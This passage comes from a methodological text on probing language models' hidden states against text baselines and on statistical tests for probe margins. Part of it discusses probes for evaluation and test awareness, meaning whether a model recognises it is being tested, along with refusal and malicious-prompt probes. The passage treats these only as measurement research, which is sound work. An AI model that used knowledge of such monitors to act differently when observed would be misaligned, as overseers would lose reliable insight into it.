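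All of these comparisons subtract one score from another, which can hide what a representation adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the probe both inputs at once. With a baseline B and a representation H, the usual comparison is

score(H) − score(B),

and theirs is

score(B and H together) − score(B).

The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a text contains 100 words to label as noun or verb: "dog" 40 times, always as a noun; "eat" 40 times, always as a verb; and "walk" 20 times, 10 as a noun and 10 as a verb. Let B be the word's identity. Let H be a number that is 1 when "walk" is a noun, −1 when it is a verb, and 0 for the other words.

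| Input to the probe | "dog" and "eat" (of 80) | "walk" (of 20) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| H | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B and H together | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A joint probe on B and H gains 10 points over B alone, because H supplies exactly the information that the word's identity lacks. Subtracting B's separate score from H's gives −30 points, which wrongly suggests that H is worse than useless. For ideal probes, the joint gain is never smaller than this difference, since a joint probe can use H alone. With limited data it can be smaller, because the extra inputs make overfitting easier.

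Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits. For a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, let H_V(T | B) be the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in the family can achieve from B. The conditional information is then

H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, H).

For a continuous label, squared error can replace the log loss. Dividing the reduction in squared error by the label's variance then gives the gain in R², which is R²(B, H) − R²(B).

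In their experiments, B was the embedding layer. For parts of speech in ELMo, the first layer above the embeddings beat the second by 0.04 bits under separate scoring (0.20 against 0.16) and by 0.02 under joint scoring (0.22 against 0.20). The smaller gap under joint scoring supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of the first layer's lead came from words being easier to recognise there. In RoBERTa, the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in the later layers was limited to information already available from the embeddings. Information added by context remained accessible much deeper into the network.

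The choice of method mattered less for other labels. Joint scoring narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations and left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged. It also agreed with U on Othello, where adding the network's activations to the disc-placement features lowered linear accuracy by 0.001 on black/white labels and raised it by 0.18 on mine/theirs labels.

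The joint gain still depends on the headroom, which is how much there was to gain. In the simulated studies, Garg repeated the analysis with linear probes throughout. When the studies became noisier, the joint gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and the estimated headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 in both cases, although the drop in the gain alone would suggest that the representation had become half as good.

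That correction requires an estimate of the ceiling. When the ceiling is fixed at 1, as it is for most of the language-model claims, a lower U could reflect either a weaker representation or a harder dataset.

### Why a text model can always catch up

A network computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about a label than the prompt does. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S), measures how much knowing the prompt S reduces uncertainty about the label T. For any function φ, including a language model,

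I(T; φ(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Anyone with the prompt can run the network on it and apply the probe, so the network and probe together are a text classifier. A strong enough text model can therefore match any probe, in the extreme case by copying the network and probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* adds that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle recover a sentence from its hidden states, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. It argues that searching for syntax in the vectors makes no sense on this definition, and suggests studying how easily a probe can extract the information instead.

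Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but reject mutual information as the goal. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to a reader without the key. Decryption adds no information but makes the existing information usable, and a language model can do the same with a sentence.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, use a measure that accounts for the probe's limits. They compare the average log loss of a learner's predictions with and without the representation, after the learner has seen N labelled examples. On this measure, processing a text can increase or decrease the information a learner gets from it. With very few examples of grammatical relations, BERT's long vectors led to overfitting and gave worse predictions than using no vectors.

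Their learning curves also show that, in part-of-speech tagging, probes on random word vectors started far behind probes on fastText vectors but slowly came close as the number of training examples grew. The vectors never changed, so the gap shrank only because the probes had learned more from the extra examples.

A margin over a text baseline therefore measures how much easier the network makes a label to predict, for a given type of probe and number of labels. The margin can reflect facts learned in training (such as that Lima is in Peru), information computed from the prompt, or wording that the baseline missed. Only a well-chosen floor can separate these. The Othello floor does so for flips because it includes everything about the moves except their effect on other discs. A spelling floor is much less specific, since it leaves out everything the model has learned about a name.

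### How the choice of floor changes the verdict

Garg scored the linear black/white Othello probe against three floors, each using more information than the last. The first floor uses only the square's position and the move number. It scores 0.62, and the probe recovers 33% of the headroom above it. Adding details of the last few moves raises the floor to 0.66 and lowers the share recovered to 24%. With the full record of disc placement, that share (U) is −0.30, meaning the probe scores below the floor. Depending on the floor, the same probe can look like modest evidence of a board representation or no evidence at all.

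A similar reversal occurs with word vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared BERT with vectors that only identify each word and with fastText vectors, which also group similar words. For parts of speech in Turkish, BERT scores 0.52 bits higher than the identity-only vectors but 0.13 bits lower than fastText. BERT beats the identity-only vectors in all eleven languages tested, but it beats fastText in only five.

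For place coordinates, Barenholtz provides several alternatives to a spelling floor, all using static vectors, which give a word or an entity the same numbers in every context. Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors are more specific than word vectors because each belongs to one Wikipedia article, and so to one particular place. The table applies Garg's formula, with a ceiling of 1, to the latitude scores Barenholtz reports for 5,984 held-out places.

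| Floor | Floor R² | U, Pythia-2.8B (R² 0.77) | U, Llama-2-7B (R² 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

With the entity vectors as the floor, Pythia's lead disappears and Llama's U drops to about half. But the entity vectors have two advantages. Each one is already tied to a specific place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. R² also doesn't reflect how much closer Pythia's predictions typically are. Half of them fall within 1,192 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

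A still higher floor uses only country membership. Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its true country, which gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude, above Llama's 0.88 on the same places. This floor is far too strict as a test for surface cues, because recognising the country from a name already takes knowledge. But it is the relevant comparison for the claim that the model has a map and not just a list of countries, and Llama's overall R² falls below it. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe, which is some evidence of finer detail.

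Garg recommends choosing the floor based on the scientific question, before looking at the probe's score. If no single floor is the obvious choice, Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly informative ones. Readers can then see which kinds of information account for the score, although small differences between probe and floor still need to be checked against sampling error.

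## Test sets on which surface cues fail or mislead

Garg's baselines show how much of a probe's score simple inputs could explain, but not which information the probe uses. As with the harmful-prompt probes, finding that out requires test items where the surface cue and the claimed concept imply different labels.

### Why a high baseline leaves a claim undecided

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe for test awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. They used sentences from Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, which another language model labeled as showing awareness or not. The probe was 95.1% accurate. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a bag-of-words classifier reaches 96.5% accuracy on the same sentences, with "test", "hypothetical" and "testing" as its strongest features.

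This doesn't refute the claim, because a model that notices a test and writes about it will usually write the word "test". The word and the awareness then occur in the same sentences, and a probe that detects either one scores well. The word classifier mislabels only about 48 of the 1,370 test sentences, too few to separate the two explanations, especially if some of the labels are wrong. *PRISM* also doesn't settle Abdelnabi and Salem's main finding, that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes how often the model complies, which is a separate claim from the probe's accuracy.

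High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has learned its concept either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts without using any examples of the target concept, and they still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

A simple model shows which test items would help. Suppose a probe computes

score = a·y + b·c,

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the true label, c is +1 or −1 depending on what the cue suggests, and c is 0 if the cue is absent. The probe is right when the score has the same sign as y.

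| Probe | Cue agrees (c = y) | Cue absent (c = 0) | Cue reversed (c = −y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only (a = 1, b = 0) | right | right | right |
| Cue only (a = 0, b = 1) | right | guesses | wrong |
| Both (a = 0.4, b = 0.6) | right | right | wrong |

If the cue always agrees with the label in the training data, a probe can fit the labels equally well using the concept or the cue. The penalty on large weights then favours whichever of the two varies more in the activations. A probe can therefore fail on reversed cues even though the activations contain the concept, as may have happened with the harmless rewrites of harmful prompts. Success on reversed cues is stronger evidence, because a probe that uses only the cue would get every item wrong.

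### Requests with misleading words

Before an AI agent chooses a tool, it has to work out what a request needs. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests by whether the answer needs outside information ("Source"), whether it needs a calculation or comparison ("Transformation"), and whether the user wants an action that changes something ("World Effect"). They trained one linear probe per label on 1,600 requests, using the last token of the prompt. A request counts as correct only if all three predictions are right, so guessing scores 12.5%.

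They also had GPT-5 write requests whose wording suggests the wrong label on one axis, and kept 220 that passed a review by another language model. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

| Predictor (all three labels right, %) | Main test | Deceptive requests | Drop |
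|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| The same plus runs of characters | 86.0 | 35.9 | 50.1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 | 46.9 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 60.5 | 33.6 |

The probe's margin over the word classifier doubles, from 10.8 to 21.8 points. Probes on three other models scored between 58.2% and 62.3% on the deceptive requests, so the result isn't particular to Llama. The sentence embeddings already reflect which words are related but do no better than word counts, so the probe's lead is unlikely to come from vocabulary knowledge alone.

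The doubling makes the probe look more robust than it is, partly because there is less room for a large margin when both scores are high. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, the probe's advantage is smaller on the deceptive requests than on the main test. On the main test, the probe's odds are 15.7 to 1 and the word classifier's are 5.0 to 1, a ratio of 3.2. On the deceptive requests, the ratio is 2.4.

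The probe also loses more than a third of its accuracy, whereas a probe that detected only what the request needs would lose none. The accuracy on the targeted axis shows that the loss is uneven across the axes.

| Targeted axis (accuracy, %) | Deceptive requests | Probe, main test | Probe, deceptive | Words, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Transformation | 70 | 97.3 | 67.1 | 44.3 |
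| World Effect | 73 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 79.5 |

The probe's accuracy barely drops on World Effect, so it can apparently distinguish an instruction the user wants carried out from one the request only mentions. It gets a third of the requests wrong on Transformation, so it probably relies on words that usually signal a calculation.

The misleading words explain only part of the loss. The probe was right on the targeted axis for 174 of the 220 requests, but right on all three axes for only 133. In the other 41, it failed on an axis where GPT-5 had no instruction to plant a misleading cue, so these requests must have been unfamiliar in other ways too. Choo and colleagues wrote a control for each deceptive request, but left the controls out of the comparison because they also changed the correct label. Requests with the same style and labels but no misleading words would separate the effect of the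 cue from that of unfamiliarity.

The cues also misled the word classifier less than intended. It scored below 50% only on Transformation, and it scored 79.5% on World Effect, so other words often indicated the correct answer. Choo and colleagues didn't select requests based on any classifier's performance. This is fairer than keeping only the requests that the word classifier gets wrong, which would guarantee a low baseline, but it leaves some useful cues in the test.

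The choice of layer may have hurt the probe. The team chose each layer using 160 ordinary requests, where surface cues work. For Transformation they used layer 7 of 32, which beat several deeper layers by a single request. A probe on a deeper layer might rely less on the cues, but validation on ordinary requests can't show this.

### Everyday requests in benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train probes for it on benchmark questions and everyday chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose by putting the content of one kind of prompt into the format of the other. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took its everyday messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

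| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe: called evaluation (%) | Repaired probe: called evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Everyday requests | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and requests. Devbunova matched the two groups for length, since the typical benchmark question was more than twice as long as the typical request. The probe still labelled 94.5% of the requests reformatted with a benchmark layout as evaluations. When the same requests were made more formal but had no benchmark layout, it labelled almost none of them as evaluations. The probe was therefore responding to layout, not length or tone.

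The 94.5% may not all be mistakes. An everyday question with four answer options looks like a test question, and only its origin makes it "ordinary use". A probe that really detected evaluations might also flag it. Conversely, the opening line of a benchmark dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a benchmark.

To repair the probe, Devbunova pooled all four groups so that layout no longer predicted the label, then trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The repaired probe classified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as evaluations, and Devbunova concludes that it had learned the context.

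The probe could instead have learned which dataset each prompt came from, since every source in the pooled data has only one label. Prompts from the four benchmarks are always "evaluation", and ShareGPT requests are always "ordinary use", even after DeepSeek-V3 has rewritten them. A probe that recognised the benchmarks' style and DeepSeek's phrasing would get nearly everything right. The perfect score on the dialogue lines fits this explanation, because those lines say so little about evaluation. Length may also help, since the dialogue lines are shorter and the length matching covered only the original two groups.

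Devbunova reports no word baseline on the repaired data. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same split would provide one and take little compute. If it also scored above 95%, the repaired probe's success would be as hard to interpret as the test-awareness result.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four-way dataset to test probes trained on other prompts. Across ten Gemma models, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, even at each model's best layer. These scores are much lower than the repaired probe's, which is consistent with that probe having learned features of the datasets, but the models and the type of probe also differed.

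Holding out whole datasets is a more direct test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which studies classifiers for malicious prompts, does this and also trains a classifier to predict each prompt's dataset from the activations. If that classifier succeeds, the probe could use dataset identity as a shortcut. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets, compared with about 0.01 between random splits of the pooled data. A good score on a random split is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on prompts from a new source. Testing the repaired probe this way would require several sources in each of the four groups.

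Rewriting also introduces artefacts. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when it reformatted a request. The standard probe flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

A rewrite also has to change the cue that separates the classes. Nayan and colleagues rewrote the prompts in another evaluation dataset, where one class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten prompts, which they took as evidence that it didn't rely on format. But some of the rewrites only add the same instruction to every prompt, which leaves the differences between the classes in place.

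### The same task in different frames

Keeping the task text identical and changing only the surrounding words avoids differences between datasets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. The pairs still differ in words that indicate an evaluation or ordinary use, however, and a word-count classifier can tell the prompts apart by those words.

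Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to compute it. The study combined six framings of a task as an evaluation with six framings of it as ordinary use, always around the same task text. For each combination, the probe direction was the difference between the average activations of the two versions. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.37.

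The framing could reverse the relationship between model size and score. With one framing of ordinary use, larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher (a correlation of 0.94), and with another they scored lower (−0.82). Holding the task fixed removes shortcuts in its content, but the probe still depends on the experimenter's phrasing. Testing on framings not used to train the probe would show how much of its score carries over.

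### Labels that no single word predicts

A label can also depend on a combination of words, in which case adding up evidence from individual words fails. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, started with positive and negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. Probes on Gemma 3 1B scored 100% at layer 0, even on adjectives absent from the training data, because the word vectors already grouped similar adjectives. Leung then made the label the XOR of the adjective's polarity and whether it was negated, so negation flipped the label.

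| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | negative |
| terrible | negative | positive |

Suppose a bag-of-words classifier gives "wonderful" the weight g, "terrible" the weight h and "not" the weight n, and predicts "positive" when the sum exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it needs

g > t and h + n > t,

h < t and g + n < t.

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives g + h + n > 2t, and adding the two in the second gives g + h + n < 2t. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

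The probe scored 50.0% at layer 0 and 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97%, 98% and 100% at layers 1 to 8. The early part of this rise is weak evidence that the network combines the words, because a weighted sum can get three of the four cases of any XOR right. With g = 1, h = 0, n = 1 and t = 0.5, for example, only "not wonderful" is wrong. Logistic regression scores only 50% because its best fit to balanced data gives these words no weight. No weighted sum of the words can score above 75%, as the probe did from layer 5 onwards.

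The design doesn't rule out success by more powerful word classifiers. A decision tree that knows each adjective's polarity and whether "not" occurs can solve the task without using word order. Random neurons can also make an XOR readable, as they did for "not" and "bad" in the discussion of untrained networks. A network with trained word vectors and random layers above them is therefore an important baseline, but Leung doesn't report one. The sentences are also artificial, and because the probe already scores 100%, the task can't distinguish a good representation from a slightly better one.

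### Labels that depend on the order of events

A stronger design limits the accuracy of every method that ignores order, however powerful. One experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B about 4,000 simulated session logs from a login system. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. The probe had to identify the current state, which is never given in the logs, from six options such as "logged in", "one failure", "two failures" and "locked".

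Consider a session with one failed login, one successful login and one logout. If the failure comes first, the logout resets the count and the state is "zero failures". If the failure comes last, the state is "one failure". A method that only counts events has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can do no better than choose the more common state. Its highest possible accuracy is

Σ_m P(m) · max_s P(s | m),

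where m is a collection of events without their order and s is a state.

| Predictor (accuracy, %) | All positions | Positions where order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 76.9 | 53 |
| Best possible method without order | – | 60.4 |
| Probe | 88.6 | 80.8 |

The probe beats the limit by 20.4 points. No classifier that ignores order could close this gap, even with more training data, so a weak baseline can't explain it. The probe's margin over the text classifier also more than doubles, as it did on the deceptive requests, but here the probe's own accuracy falls by less than 8 points. A probe on an untrained network scored much lower than the one on the trained network.

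A probe can use the order of events without tracking the account. In the three-event example, the last event alone distinguishes the two states, and a last-token probe has easy access to recent events. A baseline that reads the last few events in order would test how well this shortcut works.

The probe's errors suggest that it responded partly to how long ago the last failed login occurred. Where order mattered, it was right only 50.8% of the time when choosing between "two failures" and "locked", which requires counting. It recognised "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed login, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when most of its errors were "locked". As more uneventful turns passed, its accuracy on accounts that really were locked rose from 59% to as much as 96%, even though the number of failures hadn't changed.

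This design works only if someone knows the exact rules that turn events into labels. That is possible for a login system or a board game, but much harder for concepts such as harmfulness or evaluation awareness.

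## How large a margin counts as evidence

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with the strongest of several text baselines and found margins from 25.4 points to below zero. The smaller margins depend on the choice of baseline, layer and statistical test.

### Six labels and four text baselines

Kazei asked three small language models 784 factual questions and probed each model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. The set has 296 questions about facts from before the knowledge cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) and 488 about later facts. Qwen3-1.7B labelled each answer as correct, a refusal or a confabulation (a confident wrong answer).

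The probes are logistic regressions on 16 summary dimensions of the hidden state. Kazei trained them on four fifths of the questions, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this so that every question was in the test set once. Each score is for the best of 29 layers.

The baselines use the same five splits. The first is TF-IDF. The second uses eight numbers that describe the question, such as its length and the year it mentions. The third adds the question's subject area to those numbers, and the fourth also adds its category (well known, obscure or after the cutoff). The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B and leaves out the third baseline, which never beat all the others.

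| Label (accuracy, %) | Questions | Majority class | TF-IDF | Eight numbers | Numbers, subject, category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
| The same, after the cutoff only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 87.0 | 9.6 |
| Before or after the cutoff | 784 | 62.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 | – | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| Correct answer | 784 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
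| Correct, before the cutoff only | 296 | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Correct, obscure questions only | 153 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

On Gemma 2 2B, the probe for refusal or confabulation leads by 16.3 points, and on Llama 3.2 3B by 2.2.

The cutoff probe is the most accurate but beats its shallow baseline by only 3.0 points, because nearly every question about later events names a year, which the baseline can also detect. The correctness probes beat their baselines by at most 3.0 points, less than the standard deviation of their accuracy across the five test sets (3.1 to 6.3 points). Qwen's refusal probes lead by about four times the standard deviation of their own accuracy.

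### Choosing the strongest baseline

In Kazei, the probe for correct answers to obscure questions beats the TF-IDF baseline by 5.3 points but trails a baseline that uses eight simple numbers by 2.5. The strongest baseline differs between labels and is hard to guess in advance, so it makes sense to run several.

The baselines should also include always guessing the majority class. On Llama's answers to questions from before the cutoff, always guessing "correct" is 80.7% accurate, while the best text baseline reaches 79.4%. The probe's lead over the strongest baseline is therefore 4.4 points rather than 5.8.

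A probe can beat a weak baseline while doing no better than guessing. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both halves of a pair, which guessing achieves 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, which was enough to pass the comparison with a baseline that got every pair wrong. But the criterion, set in advance, was to beat all four baselines, and the probe failed against the other three. One of those, which used the text and the model's observed choice, reached 19.5%.

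If a probe must have a significant lead over every baseline, with each test at the 5% level, no correction for multiple tests is needed. A probe that is really no better than one of the baselines has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But this requirement also makes real leads harder to establish.

A stronger baseline can also change what the comparison tests. Kazei's fullest baseline includes a category that is a person's judgement of how hard the question is, not a surface feature. Without that category, the probe leads the baseline on correctness across all questions by 4.5 points, which is how much it adds to surface features. Including the category reduces the lead to 2.4 points, which is how much the probe adds for someone who already has a rough idea of difficulty.

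The model's own output may be a better predictor than any text classifier. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether shortcuts would affect a model's answers to families of physics questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of TF-IDF, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty. With 135 families, the interval for the 0.033 difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141.

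Something similar may apply to Kazei's refusals, which nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 confabulations about later events, all of the refusals and 10% of the confabulations began with a typical refusal word. At those rates, a rule based only on the first generated word would be about 94% accurate on later events, compared with 87.0% for the probe. The 9.6-point margin is still good evidence that the activations contain information that word counts can't extract from the question. But that information may be little more than the model's next word, and Kazei also concludes that the probe detects a commitment to a refusal opening, not general self-knowledge.

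### Giving the baseline an equal chance

The probe and the baseline should use the same training and test items, and researchers should tune both with similar care. For a text classifier baseline, that includes trying character n-grams and a nonlinear model.

Choosing a layer is a form of tuning as well. Suppose that every layer and every baseline is equally good, so that their scores differ only by noise with standard deviation s. The highest of 29 independent scores is on average 2.0s above the true accuracy, and the highest of four is 1.0s above it. The probe would then lead by about 1.0s without being any better. For an accuracy near 80% on 784 questions,

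s = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 784) = 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors. When Kazei shuffled the labels, the best layer led by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of the shuffles. A lead of about one point is therefore no evidence. Shuffling removes all signal, though, so the effect could be different when probe and baseline both predict the label well.

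Nested cross-validation removes this advantage. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains, it uses an inner loop to make all the choices and an outer loop only to score the result. For Kazei's probes, one would set aside a fifth of the questions, divide the rest into three parts, and use those parts to find the layer with the best average score. One would then retrain the probe at that layer on the other four fifths and score it once on the questions set aside. Repeating this for each fifth takes 5 × (3 × 29 + 1) = 440 small regressions per label, compared with 145 in the original design. The baseline goes through the same procedure, except that the inner loop is used to choose features instead of a layer.

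The effect of choosing a layer by its test score seems to vary. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by test score instead of validation score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed whether the chosen layer scored higher than the network's output layer. Luck on the test data accounts for only part of these differences, because choosing by validation score sometimes selects a worse layer.

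*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much smaller effects for correctness probes. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation on one model and 0.026 lower on another. But the ordinary version used a number of dimensions fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing that number on the test folds would have raised the AUROC.

Another option is to choose the layer using a different label from the one the probe predicts. Subhnil and colleagues chose the layers for their failing-step probes by how well each layer predicted whether the final answer was correct, without using the failing steps.

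Nested cross-validation doesn't correct for related items appearing in both the training and the test data. Kazei's questions come from 21 files of templates, such as one that asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year, and questions from the same template can end up in both sets. Kazei expects this overlap to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but didn't test it.

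### Testing the difference on the same items

The probe and the baseline classify the same N test questions, and only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the margin. Let b be the number that only the probe gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The margin is (b − c)/N.

McNemar's test treats each of these disagreements as a coin toss. If probe and baseline are equally accurate, a disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the exact p-value for b > c is

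p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from b + c. When there are many disagreements, z = (b − c)/√(b + c) gives nearly the same answer, with z above 1.96 corresponding to p below 0.05.

For example, a 3-point margin on 1,000 items means that the probe gets 30 more items right than the baseline. If the two disagree on 100 items, split 65 to 35 in the probe's favor, p is 0.004. If they disagree on 300, split 165 to 135, p is about 0.09. The margin is the same, but chance is a more plausible explanation for it in the second case.

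McNemar's test works only for answers that are right or wrong. For AUROC, researchers can use the paired bootstrap. They draw N items from the test set with replacement, compute the probe's and the baseline's AUROC on that sample, and record the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap can be too lenient when disagreements are rare, as *Lost in the Request* (2026) warns. Suppose there are only five disagreements and all favour the probe. McNemar's test gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.06. A bootstrap sample shows no lead for the probe only if it misses all five items. This happens about 0.7% of the time, so the bootstrap gives p ≈ 0.01.

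Kazei judges the margins by the spread between test sets, which is only a rough guide because it reflects the probe's accuracy on a fifth of the questions and doesn't account for how often the baseline gets the same ones right. Kazei doesn't report how many questions only one of the two got right, but the error counts give an upper limit. Qwen's refusal probe made 58 errors and the baseline about 99, so there were at most about 157 such questions. The probe got about 41 more questions right than the baseline, which gives a z of at least 41/√157 = 3.3, however the errors overlap.

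For correct answers before the cutoff, the probe made about 45 errors and the baseline about 54. Depending on how many of these errors they share, z could be from 0.9 to 3.0. Papers should publish b and c, because the two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell whether a small margin is noise.

### How many test items a 3-point margin needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed to detect a true margin δ. For right-or-wrong answers, one can write the formula in terms of d, the share of items on which exactly one predictor is right:

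N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a margin of that size. For a margin of 3 points, δ = 0.03.

| Share of items on which exactly one is right | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 860 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |
| 30% | about 2,610 |

If Kazei's probe and baseline disagree on 20% of the questions from before the cutoff, confirming a 3-point margin would take nearly six times the 296 questions available. With 296, one could reliably detect only margins of about 7 points or more. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the same point about language research in general, where researchers using small test sets can detect only large improvements.

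Standard calculators can understate the number of test items needed to compare two accuracies. For accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between the two sets of answers, Kotawala's formula gives 1,028 items. Three common tools and formulas lead to 515 if the user multiplies their figure for unpaired groups by one minus the correlation.

### Resampling by problem or template

The formula assumes independent items, but questions from one template tend to favour the same predictor. The number of items then has to grow by the design effect,

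1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the average group size and r is the correlation, within groups, of the difference between the two predictors. Kazei's templates have about 37 questions each. Even with r = 0.05, the design effect is 2.8, and the 784 questions would carry as much information as 280 independent ones. In one of Kotawala's comparisons between language models, detecting a 6.6-point gap took 432 independent questions but 13,621 after allowing for groups by subject.

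To allow for this, the bootstrap can draw whole templates or problems instead of single items. Subhnil and colleagues drew whole problems because their data contain many solutions to each one. With only 21 templates, the resulting interval would be rough, but ignoring the templates probably makes the interval too narrow.

Some published ranges cover a different kind of variation. Kazei drew 30 random samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On Llama's answers to questions from before the cutoff, the margin ranged from 5.2 to 19.5 points. But Llama got only 57 of these questions wrong, so every sample contained the same 57 wrong answers and only the right answers varied. A bootstrap over individual questions, with a fixed layer and a TF-IDF baseline, gave an interval from −2.0 to 8.5 points, and Kazei no longer treats the result as established.

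Retraining the probe with different random seeds has a similar limitation. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained each probe 50 times and counted two scores as different if their 99% intervals didn't overlap. For averaged word vectors on the odd-word-out task, the AUROC was 0.529 ± 0.002. An interval that also covered the choice of 10,000 test sentences would be about seven times as wide. The score would still be above chance, which is 0.5, but the intervals of two independently tested probes whose scores differed by 0.005 would overlap.

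### Correcting for several labels and layers

Testing several labels requires a correction, just as testing several layers against untrained networks does. For six labels, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of items needed by about half. Holm's method, which is never stricter than Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Qwen's refusal probe passes under both methods, because its z of at least 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001 or less.

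Testing several layers requires no correction for multiple comparisons if an inner loop chooses one layer for each label. A correction is needed if a paper makes claims about particular layers, such as where a signal first appears. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary in that case because neighbouring layers give similar results. A better test shuffles the labels many times and records the highest score across all layers for each shuffle. A layer's score on the real labels must then exceed 95% of these maximums.

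### Where the decision rules disagree

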